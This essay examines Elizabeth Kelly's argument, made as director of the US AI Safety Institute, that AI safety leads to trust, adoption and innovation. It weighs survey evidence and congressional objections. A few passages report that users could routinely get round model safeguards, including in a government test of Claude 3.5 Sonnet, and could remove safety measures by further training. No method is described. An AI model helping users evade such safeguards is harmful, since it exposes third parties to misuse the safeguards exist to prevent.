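# Elizabeth Kelly's argument that AI safety builds trust, adoption and innovation

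## The AI Safety Institute and where Kelly made the argument

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. She held the post from February 2024 to February 2025, and argued repeatedly in that time that safety work helps the AI industry grow. In TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), she summarized the argument as "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation." Interviewers often asked her whether safety slows innovation, and this was her usual reply.

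### The institute and its director

Kelly was an economic policy adviser at the White House when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), credits her with driving the order's domestic parts, including those on competition, privacy, and worker and consumer protection. An administration official told TIME that she had worked on the order from the beginning. Kelly is a lawyer by training and had also helped build and sell a financial technology start-up.

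Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London in November 2023, while visiting for the first global AI Safety Summit. The executive order does not name the institute, but Kelly told an audience at the Washington AI Network (2024), an events and podcast series, that it was "very much a creature of" the order. The Commerce Department set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced Kelly's appointment in February 2024.

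The institute was part of NIST, whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Any director would therefore have had reason to explain how safety serves innovation.

Kelly divided the institute's work into testing, guidance and research. The institute planned to test frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability, before their public release and share its findings with the developers. The testing focused at first on capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Kelly defined safety more broadly, telling TIME that it also included present harms such as loss of privacy and damage from synthetic images, audio and video.

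The first major guidance, released in draft on 26 July 2024, dealt with the deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models and set out seven objectives and 21 recommended practices for developers. The research addressed open technical questions, such as why models produce the outputs they do and which safeguards work. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kelly said it was unusual for one government body to do all three. She said the institute combined them because the field moved so fast that each had to inform the others.

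No company had to follow the guidance. The executive order required developers of the largest models to report on those models and their safety tests, but the reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department. "We are not a regulator," Kelly told the Washington AI Network. The institute therefore depended on companies wanting to work with it.

The institute worked with outside groups mainly through a consortium of more than 280 organisations, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and firms in fields such as health care and finance. The institute's budget was small. Kelly told TIME that senators of both parties had said to her, "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million." At CSIS her host, Gregory Allen, put the British AI safety institute's budget at about 50 million pounds a year, or roughly 65 million dollars.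 Kelly said she had what she needed to carry out the executive order. She also told the Washington AI Network that Biden had requested far more money for the institute, and that the extra money would let her look at a broader range of harms.

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreements, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also work with each company on research into evaluating and reducing risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Earlier that month Kelly had spoken of negotiating such agreements with all the leading laboratories, and had named Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

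### The statements of 2024

The argument appeared in writing on 21 May 2024, in the institute's strategic vision. Raimondo released the document as a summit of governments on AI opened in Seoul, and she announced plans the same day for an international network of safety institutes. Its audience therefore included foreign officials as well as American companies and researchers. The vision rests on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* quoted its central sentence: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation."

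Kelly repeated the sentence word for word three weeks later, on 11 June, when she presented the institute to NIST's advisory committee. It was on a slide headed "Our belief", between the institute's mission and its plan of work. NIST published her slides in the same file as Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), a talk by the agency's chief AI adviser. The committee had a professional interest in how the new unit fitted into the agency, and Kelly gave the argument as the institute's reason for existing.

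Kelly next spoke at the AWS Summit in Washington on 26 June, a conference of Amazon's cloud computing business, to Amazon's industry partners and government technology staff. According to Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety*, she told them that the institute did not intend to slow the use of generative AI, and that "the Biden administration firmly believes" that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

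Kelly gave the fullest version of her argument a month later, in a POLITICO newsletter on technology policy. In *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly*, Overly (2024) asked her to name an underrated big idea, and she chose this one. She added that without safety, consumers would not trust the technology or let it into their lives, and AI could not go "from a novelty to a driver of the economy." In the same interview, she said that many of the technologies meant to make AI safe were overhyped, because users could get round the safeguards too easily and could strip out safety measures by training a model further. By her own account, then, the safety on which her argument depended was still largely an aim in July 2024.

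Kelly spoke at CSIS on 31 July in a livestreamed conversation with Allen, who supposed that the viewers ranged from specialists to people who had never heard of the institute. Allen mentioned an open letter that had called for a pause in AI research, and asked what she would say to people who think that being safe means slowing down. Kelly answered that she did not see safety and innovation as at odds, because safety builds trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation.

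The Washington AI Network event on 12 August was held before a live audience in a theatre at Johns Hopkins University's Bloomberg Center. Journalists from the BBC and POLITICO questioned Kelly, and the audience included congressional staff, British diplomats, officials from several agencies and a group of new government technology recruits. Kelly made the argument twice, both times in reply to the host, Tammy Haddad. Haddad first asked how she would persuade people that AI is for everyone. Later, Haddad remarked that European officials envied American innovation and asked whether Kelly was talking about innovation as well as safety.

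The TIME interview followed on 5 September, for general readers of the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The interviewer quoted the strategic vision's line that safety is "key to unlocking innovation" and asked whether Kelly saw a tension between the two. "I really don't," she replied, and repeated her argument that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

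Kelly was scheduled to speak at Stanford Law School on 29 October, in an in-person-only seminar that the university's Cyber Policy Center announced as *How AI Safety Enables Innovation* (2024). The announcement said the seminar would explain why the institute considered a focus on safety essential to future innovation, but it did not give the reasoning.

### Breeds, promotes, enables

The order of the steps never changed in these statements, but the verbs did.

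| Date (2024) and setting | Safety to trust | Trust to adoption | Adoption to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May, strategic vision | breeds | provides confidence in | accelerates |
| 11 June, NIST advisory committee | breeds | provides confidence in | accelerates |
| 26 June, AWS Summit | breeds | breeds | breeds |
| 26 July, POLITICO | fosters | drives consumer confidence and fuels | accelerates |
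| 31 July, CSIS | promotes | promotes | drives |
| 12 August, Washington AI Network | enables | enables | enables |
| 5 September, TIME | enables | enables | enables |

"Breeds" is a strong claim. It implies that making a model safer should produce trust, so a well-tested model that the public still distrusted would count against it. The AWS version uses "breeds" for every step, so safety alone appears to cause everything that follows. The wording in the written vision is more careful. There, trust only "provides confidence in" adoption, which leaves room for a customer who trusts a product but has no use for it. In that version, innovation is already under way, and adoption makes it faster.

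The word "promotes" allows for other causes. Safety could promote adoption at the margin even if price and usefulness matter more to buyers.

"Enables" could mean only that safety makes trust possible, in which case a safe product that nobody trusts or buys would not contradict the claim. It could also mean that safety has to come first, so unsafe AI should find few users. Kelly made something close to this stronger claim only in the POLITICO interview, when she said what would happen without safety. The stronger claim is easier to test, because wide use of AI that people do not trust would be evidence against it.

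Kelly's verbs grow weaker between June and September, but that is not good evidence that she changed her mind, because most of these were spoken answers and the POLITICO and TIME interviews were edited before publication. In one of the two August versions she dropped the linking words and said that safety "enables trust, enables adoption, enables innovation", which taken literally makes safety the direct cause of all three. She seems to have been using a slogan without much concern for its exact wording. The wording does matter for judging the argument, because evidence strong enough to support "promotes" may be far too weak to support "breeds".

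### An institutional position

Kelly presented the idea as a shared view rather than her own discovery. She called it "our belief" on the slide, the administration's belief at the AWS Summit and "our view" in TIME. At CSIS she introduced it by citing "my boss, Secretary Raimondo", who had often said that the department's goal was to spur safe innovation, and she cited Raimondo again before one of the August versions.

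Raimondo put the argument more briefly. "Safety fosters innovation," she said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the strategic vision, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The vision and Kelly's remarks place trust and adoption between safety and innovation, which gives the argument a mechanism that can be examined. Neither the department nor Nextgov credited the vision's sentence to Kelly. Kelly told the Washington AI Network that Anne Bouverot, the French envoy preparing the next AI summit in Paris, had also spoken of safety enabling innovation. The argument is Kelly's in the sense that she made it publicly on behalf of the institute she ran.

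### After the institute

Kelly left the institute in February 2025, a few weeks after President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order. The new administration's plans for it were still unclear. In a farewell LinkedIn post quoted by Insurance Journal, she wrote that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation." She was still defending safety work by its value to innovation, but this time she didn't mention trust or adoption.

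Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast. Anthropic was one of the two companies that had signed testing agreements with her institute the previous August. She became its Head of Beneficial Deployments, and Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a speaker biography still online in September 2026, gives the same title. In this role she works on adoption, which she had argued AI safety would encourage. Anthropic says her team works in global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education because it expects AI to bring large humanitarian benefits in those fields fairly soon.

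Kelly still discusses trust publicly in her new job, but the argument that safety leads to trust, then adoption, then innovation does not appear in her Fortune commentary, *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), or in the remarks that the podcast We Are For Good selected from a 2026 interview with her, *Beyond the Prompt*. In those remarks, she said that organisations build trust by being clear about where AI fits and where people stay in charge, which makes trust depend on how a customer uses the product as well as on how safe the model is.

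In the Fortune piece, Kelly also wrote that charities hold back from using AI because they handle sensitive data, serve vulnerable people and "can't afford to get it wrong." This fits her earlier view that adoption depends on trust. But she put lack of time first among the obstacles. Small teams already believed that AI could help them, but learning to use it was at the bottom of a long list of tasks.

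## How each step is supposed to work, and what the evidence shows

When Gregory Allen asked Kelly at CSIS whether being safe means slowing down, she gave her usual argument and added that safety needed more resources to keep pace with AI development. Allen agreed and offered what he called an imperfect analogy. If an electric car had a 10% chance of bursting into flames, far fewer people would buy it than would buy a safer one. He thought the same was true of AI.

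In Allen's analogy, safety is a feature that customers want. A developer that delays a release to fix a fault may eventually sell more. Kelly could be right even if testing takes time, provided that the extra customers are worth more than the delay.

### From safety to trust

A customer cannot tell whether an AI model is safe by looking at it. Developers cannot always tell either, and Kelly said at CSIS that some do not know why their models produce certain outputs. The institute's tests and guidance were a way to give outsiders something to check. Its draft guidance on misuse, written for developers, encouraged them to publish more about their tests and safeguards. Kelly thought it would also help companies that buy AI know what questions to ask.

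Allen gave the example of a bank whose chief technology officer might read the guidance, then ask Google or Microsoft to show that they follow it before the bank lets customers use their system. "Exactly," replied Kelly, who had just made a similar point about the US government, another potential buyer. A developer that ignored the guidance could therefore lose a contract, even though following it is voluntary.

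The mechanism suits large buyers best. A bank has specialists and bargaining power, while someone who uses a free chatbot has neither and must rely on reputation or another party's verdict. The bank's questions are also only as useful as the practices it asks about. *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux* (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024) reports Kelly's remarks on those practices at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York on 10 December 2024. She said it was difficult for policymakers to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't." She repeated the complaint she had made to POLITICO, that users could easily get round safeguards. She added that the institute could not write guidance on the digital watermarks that identify AI-generated images because people could tamper with them too easily.

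A developer could therefore follow all the recommended practices and still sell a model whose safeguards fail. The bank would get accurate answers about the developer's procedures but learn much less about the model's risks. Kelly's admission is a good reason to fund safety research, and she described the institute's partnerships with universities, companies and civil society as its response. But her admission also means that in 2024 the institute could not yet reliably provide the safety that her argument starts from.

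A product's actual safety can also differ from how safe people believe it is, and only the belief affects what they buy. The largest survey on the subject, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), measured belief among 48,340 people in 47 countries. A University of Melbourne team ran the survey online between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the accounting firm KPMG and the university, and matched its samples to national populations by age, gender and region.

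In the team's statistical model of what predicts trust in AI, the strongest predictor by far combined the belief that current laws make AI safe to use with confidence in the organisations that develop and use it. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with only −0.08 for concern about the risks of AI. A coefficient further from zero means a stronger association. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had assurances such as human oversight, monitoring for reliability or independent checks.

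These results support Kelly's view that institutions can create trust, but they do not show that people can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Most respondents were unaware of any law or government policy that applied to AI, so their opinions of those laws can hardly be based on detailed knowledge. A reassuring advertising campaign might raise trust as much as a better safeguard would, and a thorough test that finds a serious fault should make people trust the product less.

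### From trust to adoption

Some invented numbers, which are not Kelly's, illustrate the argument behind Allen's burning car. Suppose a buyer gains 10 from a product if it is safe and loses 100 if it fails. If the chance that it is safe is 90%, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and a buyer who goes by the average outcome declines. At 95%, the expected value is +4.5 and the buyer accepts. The decision changes at about 91%, so a fairly small gain in safety produces a sale in this example.

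Now suppose that third parties, who neither bought the product nor chose to use it, bear 90 of the 100 in losses. The buyer then risks losing only 10. If the product has a 90% chance of being safe, its expected value to the buyer is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8, so the buyer accepts it. The buyer would still accept it if the chance of its being safe were 51%.

| Who bears the loss of 100 | Value to buyer, 90% safe | Value to buyer, 95% safe | Value to everyone, 90% safe | Value to everyone, 95% safe |
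|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer bears all of it | −1 | +4.5 | −1 | +4.5 |
| Buyer bears 10, third parties 90 | +8 | +9 | −1 | +4.5 |

If the product is in use, improving it from 90% to 95% is worth 5.5 to everyone combined, whoever bears the loss. A buyer who bears all the loss would pay nothing for the 90% product and up to 4.5 for the 95% one. A buyer who bears only 10 of the 100 would pay at most 1 extra for the safer product, and would have bought the 90% one anyway. So the less of the harm customers expect to suffer themselves, the less extra they will pay for safety.

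Buyers also act on their own estimate of the chance that a product is safe, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks the chance is 95% when it is 90% will buy the product at an expected loss. An accurate test would help that person by preventing the sale.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The institute prioritized risks of the kind in the table's second row. Most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would have had no part in buying the model. A bank that buys a model gains very little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from using it to design a pathogen, and may lose something if the safeguard also blocks legitimate questions. To buy the model, the bank mostly needs to trust that it will work properly for the bank.

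Legal liability can move part of the loss back to the buyer. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, made an argument very close to Kelly's on a panel at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch, *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, 2026). She said that business customers want trustworthy AI because they are the ones likely to be sued if it goes wrong. If a court would make the buyer in the example pay the full 100, the buyer would again decline at 90%. Liability works well enough for a bank whose system treats loan applicants unfairly, but badly when nobody can trace the attacker or when the damage is far larger than any company could pay.

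Allen raised a related difficulty at CSIS. He asked why the government needs its own experts if companies already want to be safe because safe products sell. Kelly replied that the stakes were high, that the technology was moving quickly, and that protecting national security and public safety was a core function of government. She added that the government had expertise in fields such as cyber defence and biological risk, and that one high standard was needed when laboratories and research groups were producing many different ones. Her answer is persuasive on misuse, but it's mainly an argument that government should protect the public, which doesn't depend on whether safety helps sell products.

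Kelly suggested one way harm to outsiders could reduce adoption. "If something goes wrong," she said at CSIS, it can be "one of the biggest blockers to innovation." Allen added that it could block adoption too. A disaster might frighten customers away from all AI products, including those of companies not involved in it. The industry as a whole would then have a strong reason to prevent one, but any single developer would have a weaker reason, because its rivals would bear some of the losses from its accident while it kept all the savings from skipping a precaution. This is a fair argument for a shared body like the institute.

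Everyday failures have not had this effect. In the Melbourne survey, 54% of people had experienced or seen inaccurate results from AI, and 56% of employees who used it said it had led them to make mistakes at work, yet AI use still grew. This is weak evidence against Kelly's claim, because her claim was about something worse than a wrong answer, and because use might have grown faster without the mistakes.

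### Trust and use in the surveys

If trust leads to adoption, people who trust AI should use it more, and few people who distrust it should use it regularly. The Melbourne survey supports the first prediction better than the second. Across the 47 countries, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, which could mean as little as once every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. That pattern fits Kelly's argument, but people in emerging economies were also much more likely to have had some AI training, which may explain part of the difference.

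The trend over time fits Kelly's argument less well. The team had asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released.

| 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work, even rarely | 54% | 67% |
| Employees whose organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |

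Gillespie and colleagues surveyed different people in the two years, so their figures show how populations changed, but not how individuals did. The figures still make it hard to argue that AI needs growing trust to spread. The team thinks trust fell partly because people had used the new tools and seen their limits. If so, adoption also lowers trust, whereas Kelly's argument would suggest that it raises trust.

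Trust could still affect some people's decisions to use AI, even if better and cheaper products have outweighed its decline. The reasons people give for not using AI offer one check. About a quarter of employees in the Melbourne survey never used it at work. Of these, 58% said that AI was not helpful or necessary for their job, and 12% said that they did not trust it. The share citing distrust was higher in the United States and several other rich countries, at between 15% and 20%. Safer AI might win over some of these people, but most non-users saw no need for AI in their jobs.

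Among employees generally, trust in AI at work correlated substantially with how often they used it (0.46). The researchers also modelled frequency of use among employees of organisations that use AI, to separate the influence of trust from that of other factors. In that model, the coefficient for trust was only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for knowing how to use AI and 0.23 for an employer's encouragement and training. Employees who reported more rules and oversight for responsible use used AI slightly less often (a coefficient of −0.09).

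The model probably understates the effect of trust somewhat. People who trust AI may be more willing to learn about it, so some of the effect attributed to knowledge may begin with trust. It is just as possible that use leads to trust, since using a tool successfully is a good way to come to trust it. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. The results do suggest that an employer who wants more use of AI would do better to start with training than with reassurance.

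Software developers took up AI early and are well placed to judge its work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. But The Decoder reported that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The 2025 survey had 49,009 responses, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), and developers complained of output that looked plausible but wasted their time.

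The 2026 survey, with 30,903 responses, shows how people can rely heavily on a tool that they only partly trust. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% said that they used AI for at least an hour a day. Asked how far they trusted its output, they answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
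| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% in 2025. The comparison is not sound because the new question offers several kinds of conditional trust. A developer who believes only what they have checked now counts as trusting. Our World in Data cautions in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that respondents choose to take part and hear of the survey mainly through Stack Overflow, and that the question about use also changed in 2026.

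Trust seems to affect what developers use AI for more than whether they use it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well and 61% to find bugs. Only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake is harder to catch in time. Users need little trust when they can easily check the result, so Kelly's argument is most plausible for tasks where they can't. Better evidence of safety could lead them to use AI for some of the tasks where they now avoid it.

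That evidence would have to concern the kind of safety the developers doubt, though, which is accuracy. A model can reliably refuse to help with a bioweapon and still write bad code, and a developer who wants good code will notice only the bad code.

### From adoption to innovation

Kelly did not explain at CSIS how adoption drives innovation, but the usual reasons are that sales fund research, customers find and report faults, and developers learn from customers which uses are worth improving. Kelly touched on fault reporting when she said that the guidance encouraged ways for people to report incidents to developers after release. Customers can also use the tools they buy to innovate themselves. Kelly spoke of faster drug discovery and large gains in programming.

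The Melbourne survey has some evidence on innovation by customers. In organisations that used AI, 59% of employees said it had increased idea generation and innovation, and 12% said it had reduced them. For revenue-generating activity, 46% reported an increase and 44% no effect. Employees were judging their own workplaces, without a comparison group, and more ideas are not necessarily better ones. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI use and innovation are connected, but they are not a reliable measure of how strong the connection is.

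In the same survey, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, with a coefficient of −0.24, and 66% of those who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. Users who do not notice a mistake will not report it, so greater trust may bring developers more customers but teach them less about faults from each one. Gillespie and colleagues recommend that employers help people match their trust to a system's reliability, rather than simply encourage more trust.

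The step from adoption to innovation also doesn't require the product to be safe. Revenue from a risky product pays for research just as well, and its users also send back complaints and ideas. If people adopt AI mainly because it is useful, adoption can speed up innovation with little contribution from safety.

Safety work can also help innovation without first increasing trust in AI. Allen suggested at CSIS that Europe might demand a safety score of 10 where the United States accepted a 5. If the two measured safety differently, American companies would need separate compliance departments and technical work for each market. Kelly agreed that common standards were one result she wanted from the international network of safety institutes. Such standards would save developers money even if customers trusted AI no more than before.

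### Electricity and aviation

Supporters of the argument often appeal to older technologies. At the 2026 summit panel, the moderator, Trevor Hughes of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, said that when electric light came to the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so afraid to touch the switches that they hired an electrician to do it for them. Hughes concluded that people will not use what they do not trust. Yet the Harrisons did use the electric light, by managing a risk that still frightened them, much as developers now use AI and check its work.

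At CSIS, Kelly compared AI with aviation, where she said American leadership on safety had fuelled innovation. She noted that other countries had adopted American safety requirements for aircraft, then added that "ours are not requirements" but guidance and best practices.

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the US Commerce Department, which would later house the AI Safety Institute, began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Leaders of the young aviation industry had asked for federal regulation because they thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without it. Their argument was similar to Kelly's, but they were arguing for binding rules. Because the law set a minimum for every carrier, passengers did not need to question an airline about its maintenance the way Allen's bank would question Google.

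The argument that safety increases demand was also easier to make for aviation. The people most at risk in a crash are usually those on board, who can decide not to fly again or persuade others not to. Customers and regulators therefore wanted much the same thing. When AI is misused for cyberattacks or biological weapons, most of the people at risk are not customers, so they can't respond by refusing to buy.

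## How the argument positioned the institute, and the case against it from opponents of regulation

Unlike the Commerce Department's powers over aviation, which Congress granted by statute, the AI Safety Institute rested on an executive order that a later president could revoke. It could test only the models that companies agreed to hand over. Kelly therefore needed the goodwill of AI companies, Congress and, with an election due in November 2024, both parties. Her claim that safety helps the industry grow gave all of them a reason to support her.

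### A partner of industry

At CSIS, Kelly presented the institute's lack of legal powers as an advantage. She said frontier models were so new that the institute had to be nimble, which was "why we're not a regulatory organization." She thought companies had "a real incentive to get this right" and were eager to work with her staff, and she hoped for "a good partnership."

A developer takes some risk in showing an unreleased model to the government, because the testers may find something embarrassing. Kelly's argument gave developers a reason to take that risk, since a safer model should win more customers. The institute also had no power to block a release, which kept the risk small.

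In September 2024 TIME asked Kelly how a Trump presidency would affect the institute. She called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and named two aims she thought all Americans shared: preventing malicious uses of AI that threaten national security and public safety, and keeping the country's lead in innovation. Earlier in the interview she had defined safety more broadly, to include privacy and synthetic media, but in her answer about Trump she kept to the part of the institute's work that Republicans were least likely to oppose.

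Raimondo made the case to the new international network of safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, she repeated that the institute was not a regulator and that safety leads to trust, adoption and innovation. She also gave a benefit that Kelly had not stressed, which was that safety work "avoids the risk of overly burdensome regulation from government, which could stifle the industry." A company that disliked regulation could support the institute for that reason alone, even if it doubted that safety would help sell its products.

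In the same text, Raimondo also made a much stricter demand: "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." Taken literally, that describes a licensing system, which would need legal powers that the institute lacked. She did not say who would certify systems or enforce the result. Few models could have passed a strict test. TIME reported that the American and British institutes had just tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that users could "routinely" get round its safeguards, as earlier research had found with other systems. Anyone who suspected that voluntary guidance was a first step towards compulsory rules could have quoted this speech as evidence.

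### Support in Congress

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) would have established the institute in law. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote it with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the other sponsors were two Democrats, two Republicans and an independent. In terms close to Kelly's own, Cantwell said the bill would promote voluntary standards, and Young said it would create "a fertile environment for AI innovation while accounting for potential risks."

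On 29 July 2024, two days before the committee considered the bill, more than 45 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House committees responsible for it. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter calling for a pause in AI research. These groups disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how fast it should develop, but they all signed the letter, which asked for voluntary standards and better tests.

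The signatories quoted the strategic vision's statement of Kelly's argument word for word, as the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats pointed out in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. They also put more weight on adoption than Kelly usually did. They wrote that many businesses saw AI's potential but held back, partly because they worried about the risks of using it, and that firms outside the technology industry could not develop their own tests.

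The signatories cited a survey in which 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. The survey supports their claim that worries slow adoption, but it is weaker support for the institute's early priorities, because testing whether AI can help someone make biological weapons does little to ease a small business's worries about customer data. Agreed voluntary standards might reduce the uncertainty over regulation, though a firm promise not to regulate might too.

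### Cruz's objections

The committee took up the bill on 31 July, the day Kelly spoke at CSIS. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, opened with a speech attacking the institute and the bill. The prepared text, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, does not mention Kelly or attack her sentence. Cruz may well have known the sentence, since he was one of the four committee leaders who had received the letter quoting it.

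Cruz argued that American innovation came from entrepreneurs who were free to take risks. He said the United States had left the early internet largely alone, and that within three decades its economy was nearly 50% larger than the European Union's. He also said private individuals had built AI without the government, and mocked the idea that "American AI can only be successful now with the government's help."

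That is the closest he came to answering Kelly. He denied that innovation depends on safety, trust and adoption coming first. This is a good reply to the strongest version of her argument, since companies had built ChatGPT and its rivals before the institute tested anything. It is a weaker reply to the claim that safety work can add to innovation already under way. The comparison with Europe doesn't settle the matter, because the two economies differ in much more than regulation. Government standards also helped the early internet. Banks and online shops came to rely on encryption standards that NIST published.

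Cruz also disputed the premise of Kelly's argument, saying that the "existential dangers" some AI companies described were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage from AI. If a danger does not exist, guarding against it does not make products safer, and official warnings about it might reduce trust.

Cruz listed "cybersecurity vulnerabilities" among the risks that Congress could guard against now, so he and Kelly agreed on at least one of her main priorities. The institute was not mainly testing for human extinction. Kelly and Cruz disagreed more about how much evidence the government should wait for, and waiting is a poor policy for harms that would be very large the first time they happened.

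Cruz's most detailed charge was regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules or agencies for their own benefit. He said well-connected AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. The rules, he argued, protect these companies from smaller competitors while "real innovation" moves to China. According to MeriTalk, he called the institute "radical" and said the bill would permanently establish in law a body controlled by White House appointees and large technology companies.

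If he was right, two steps of Kelly's argument fail. Buyers would have little reason to trust a safety verdict from a body that the largest developers controlled. Adoption would also produce less innovation, because the extra sales would go to established companies that no longer faced new rivals.

The charge had some basis. Kelly had come from the White House, and Paul Christiano, her head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI. A senior Republican aide made the same complaint to Axios about government hiring. Kelly's later move to Anthropic would have given Cruz another example. However, few people outside the leading companies knew how to test frontier models, so an institute that refused to hire from those companies would have struggled to do its job. The companies' support for the bill doesn't settle the question, because they would have supported either a captured agency or a useful one.

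Supporters of the bill had two answers. The first was that the guidance was voluntary, so a start-up could ignore it. This answers the claim that the bill itself was heavy-handed regulation, but it is less convincing about what might come later. MeriTalk reported Cruz's complaint that Biden's order had NIST guide other agencies and private industry in developing "standards by which to regulate AI." Kelly told CSIS that she hoped buyers, including the government, would use the guidance to question developers. A small developer that wanted those customers might have to follow the guidance anyway, and the cost would be a larger share of its revenue. In an invented example, spending $1 million a year on compliance would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion and 10% at one with sales of $10 million.

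The second answer was that smaller companies also backed the bill. Axios described the institute's supporters as companies "big and small", and the signatories of the July letter included Clarifai, Leela AI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Small developers would have little reason to campaign for a body designed to shut them out. But some of the small signatories, such as BABL AI, which audits algorithms, and Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks, could expect more business from new standards. Cruz had predicted that broad AI regulation would mainly enrich "the consultant and contractor class."

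### What became of the bill

Cruz had filed an amendment to replace the whole bill. Axios reported that the amendment would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on regulations included in Biden's executive order and similar documents, and required congressional approval for the Commerce Department's major AI rules. The committee instead approved the bill by voice vote.

The committee did accept a Cruz amendment on a different subject. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that the amendment would forbid federal agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess the systems' effects on different groups. The amendment did not affect the institute's testing. IT Brew quoted a committee spokesperson as saying that Cantwell had accepted it "knowing there will be many opportunities to fix the legislation."

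There were fewer opportunities than she expected. The House Science Committee approved its own bipartisan version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). In October, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined more than 60 other organisations in asking congressional leaders to agree on a final text before the end of the year. Anthropic and Google, which had not signed in July, signed this time. Congress passed neither bill before its term ended in January 2025, so both lapsed. A committee in each chamber and most of the industry had accepted the argument, but the institute was still not established in law when Trump took office.

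### From the platform to the new name

The Republican Party had already taken a position much like Cruz's. Its July 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted by MeriTalk. That sentence did not mention the institute, but it described the policy behind the institute as an obstacle to innovation.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunity, not its safety, and that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. He also warned that large companies asking for safety regulation might be seeking their own advantage. Kelly had told CSIS that the summit would have a track on safety and that she wanted her institute's work to inform it, but the administration left the institute out of the American delegation. Like Cruz, Vance did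 not address Kelly's argument directly, but he spoke of safety and opportunity as competing for attention, whereas she had said that safety produced opportunity.

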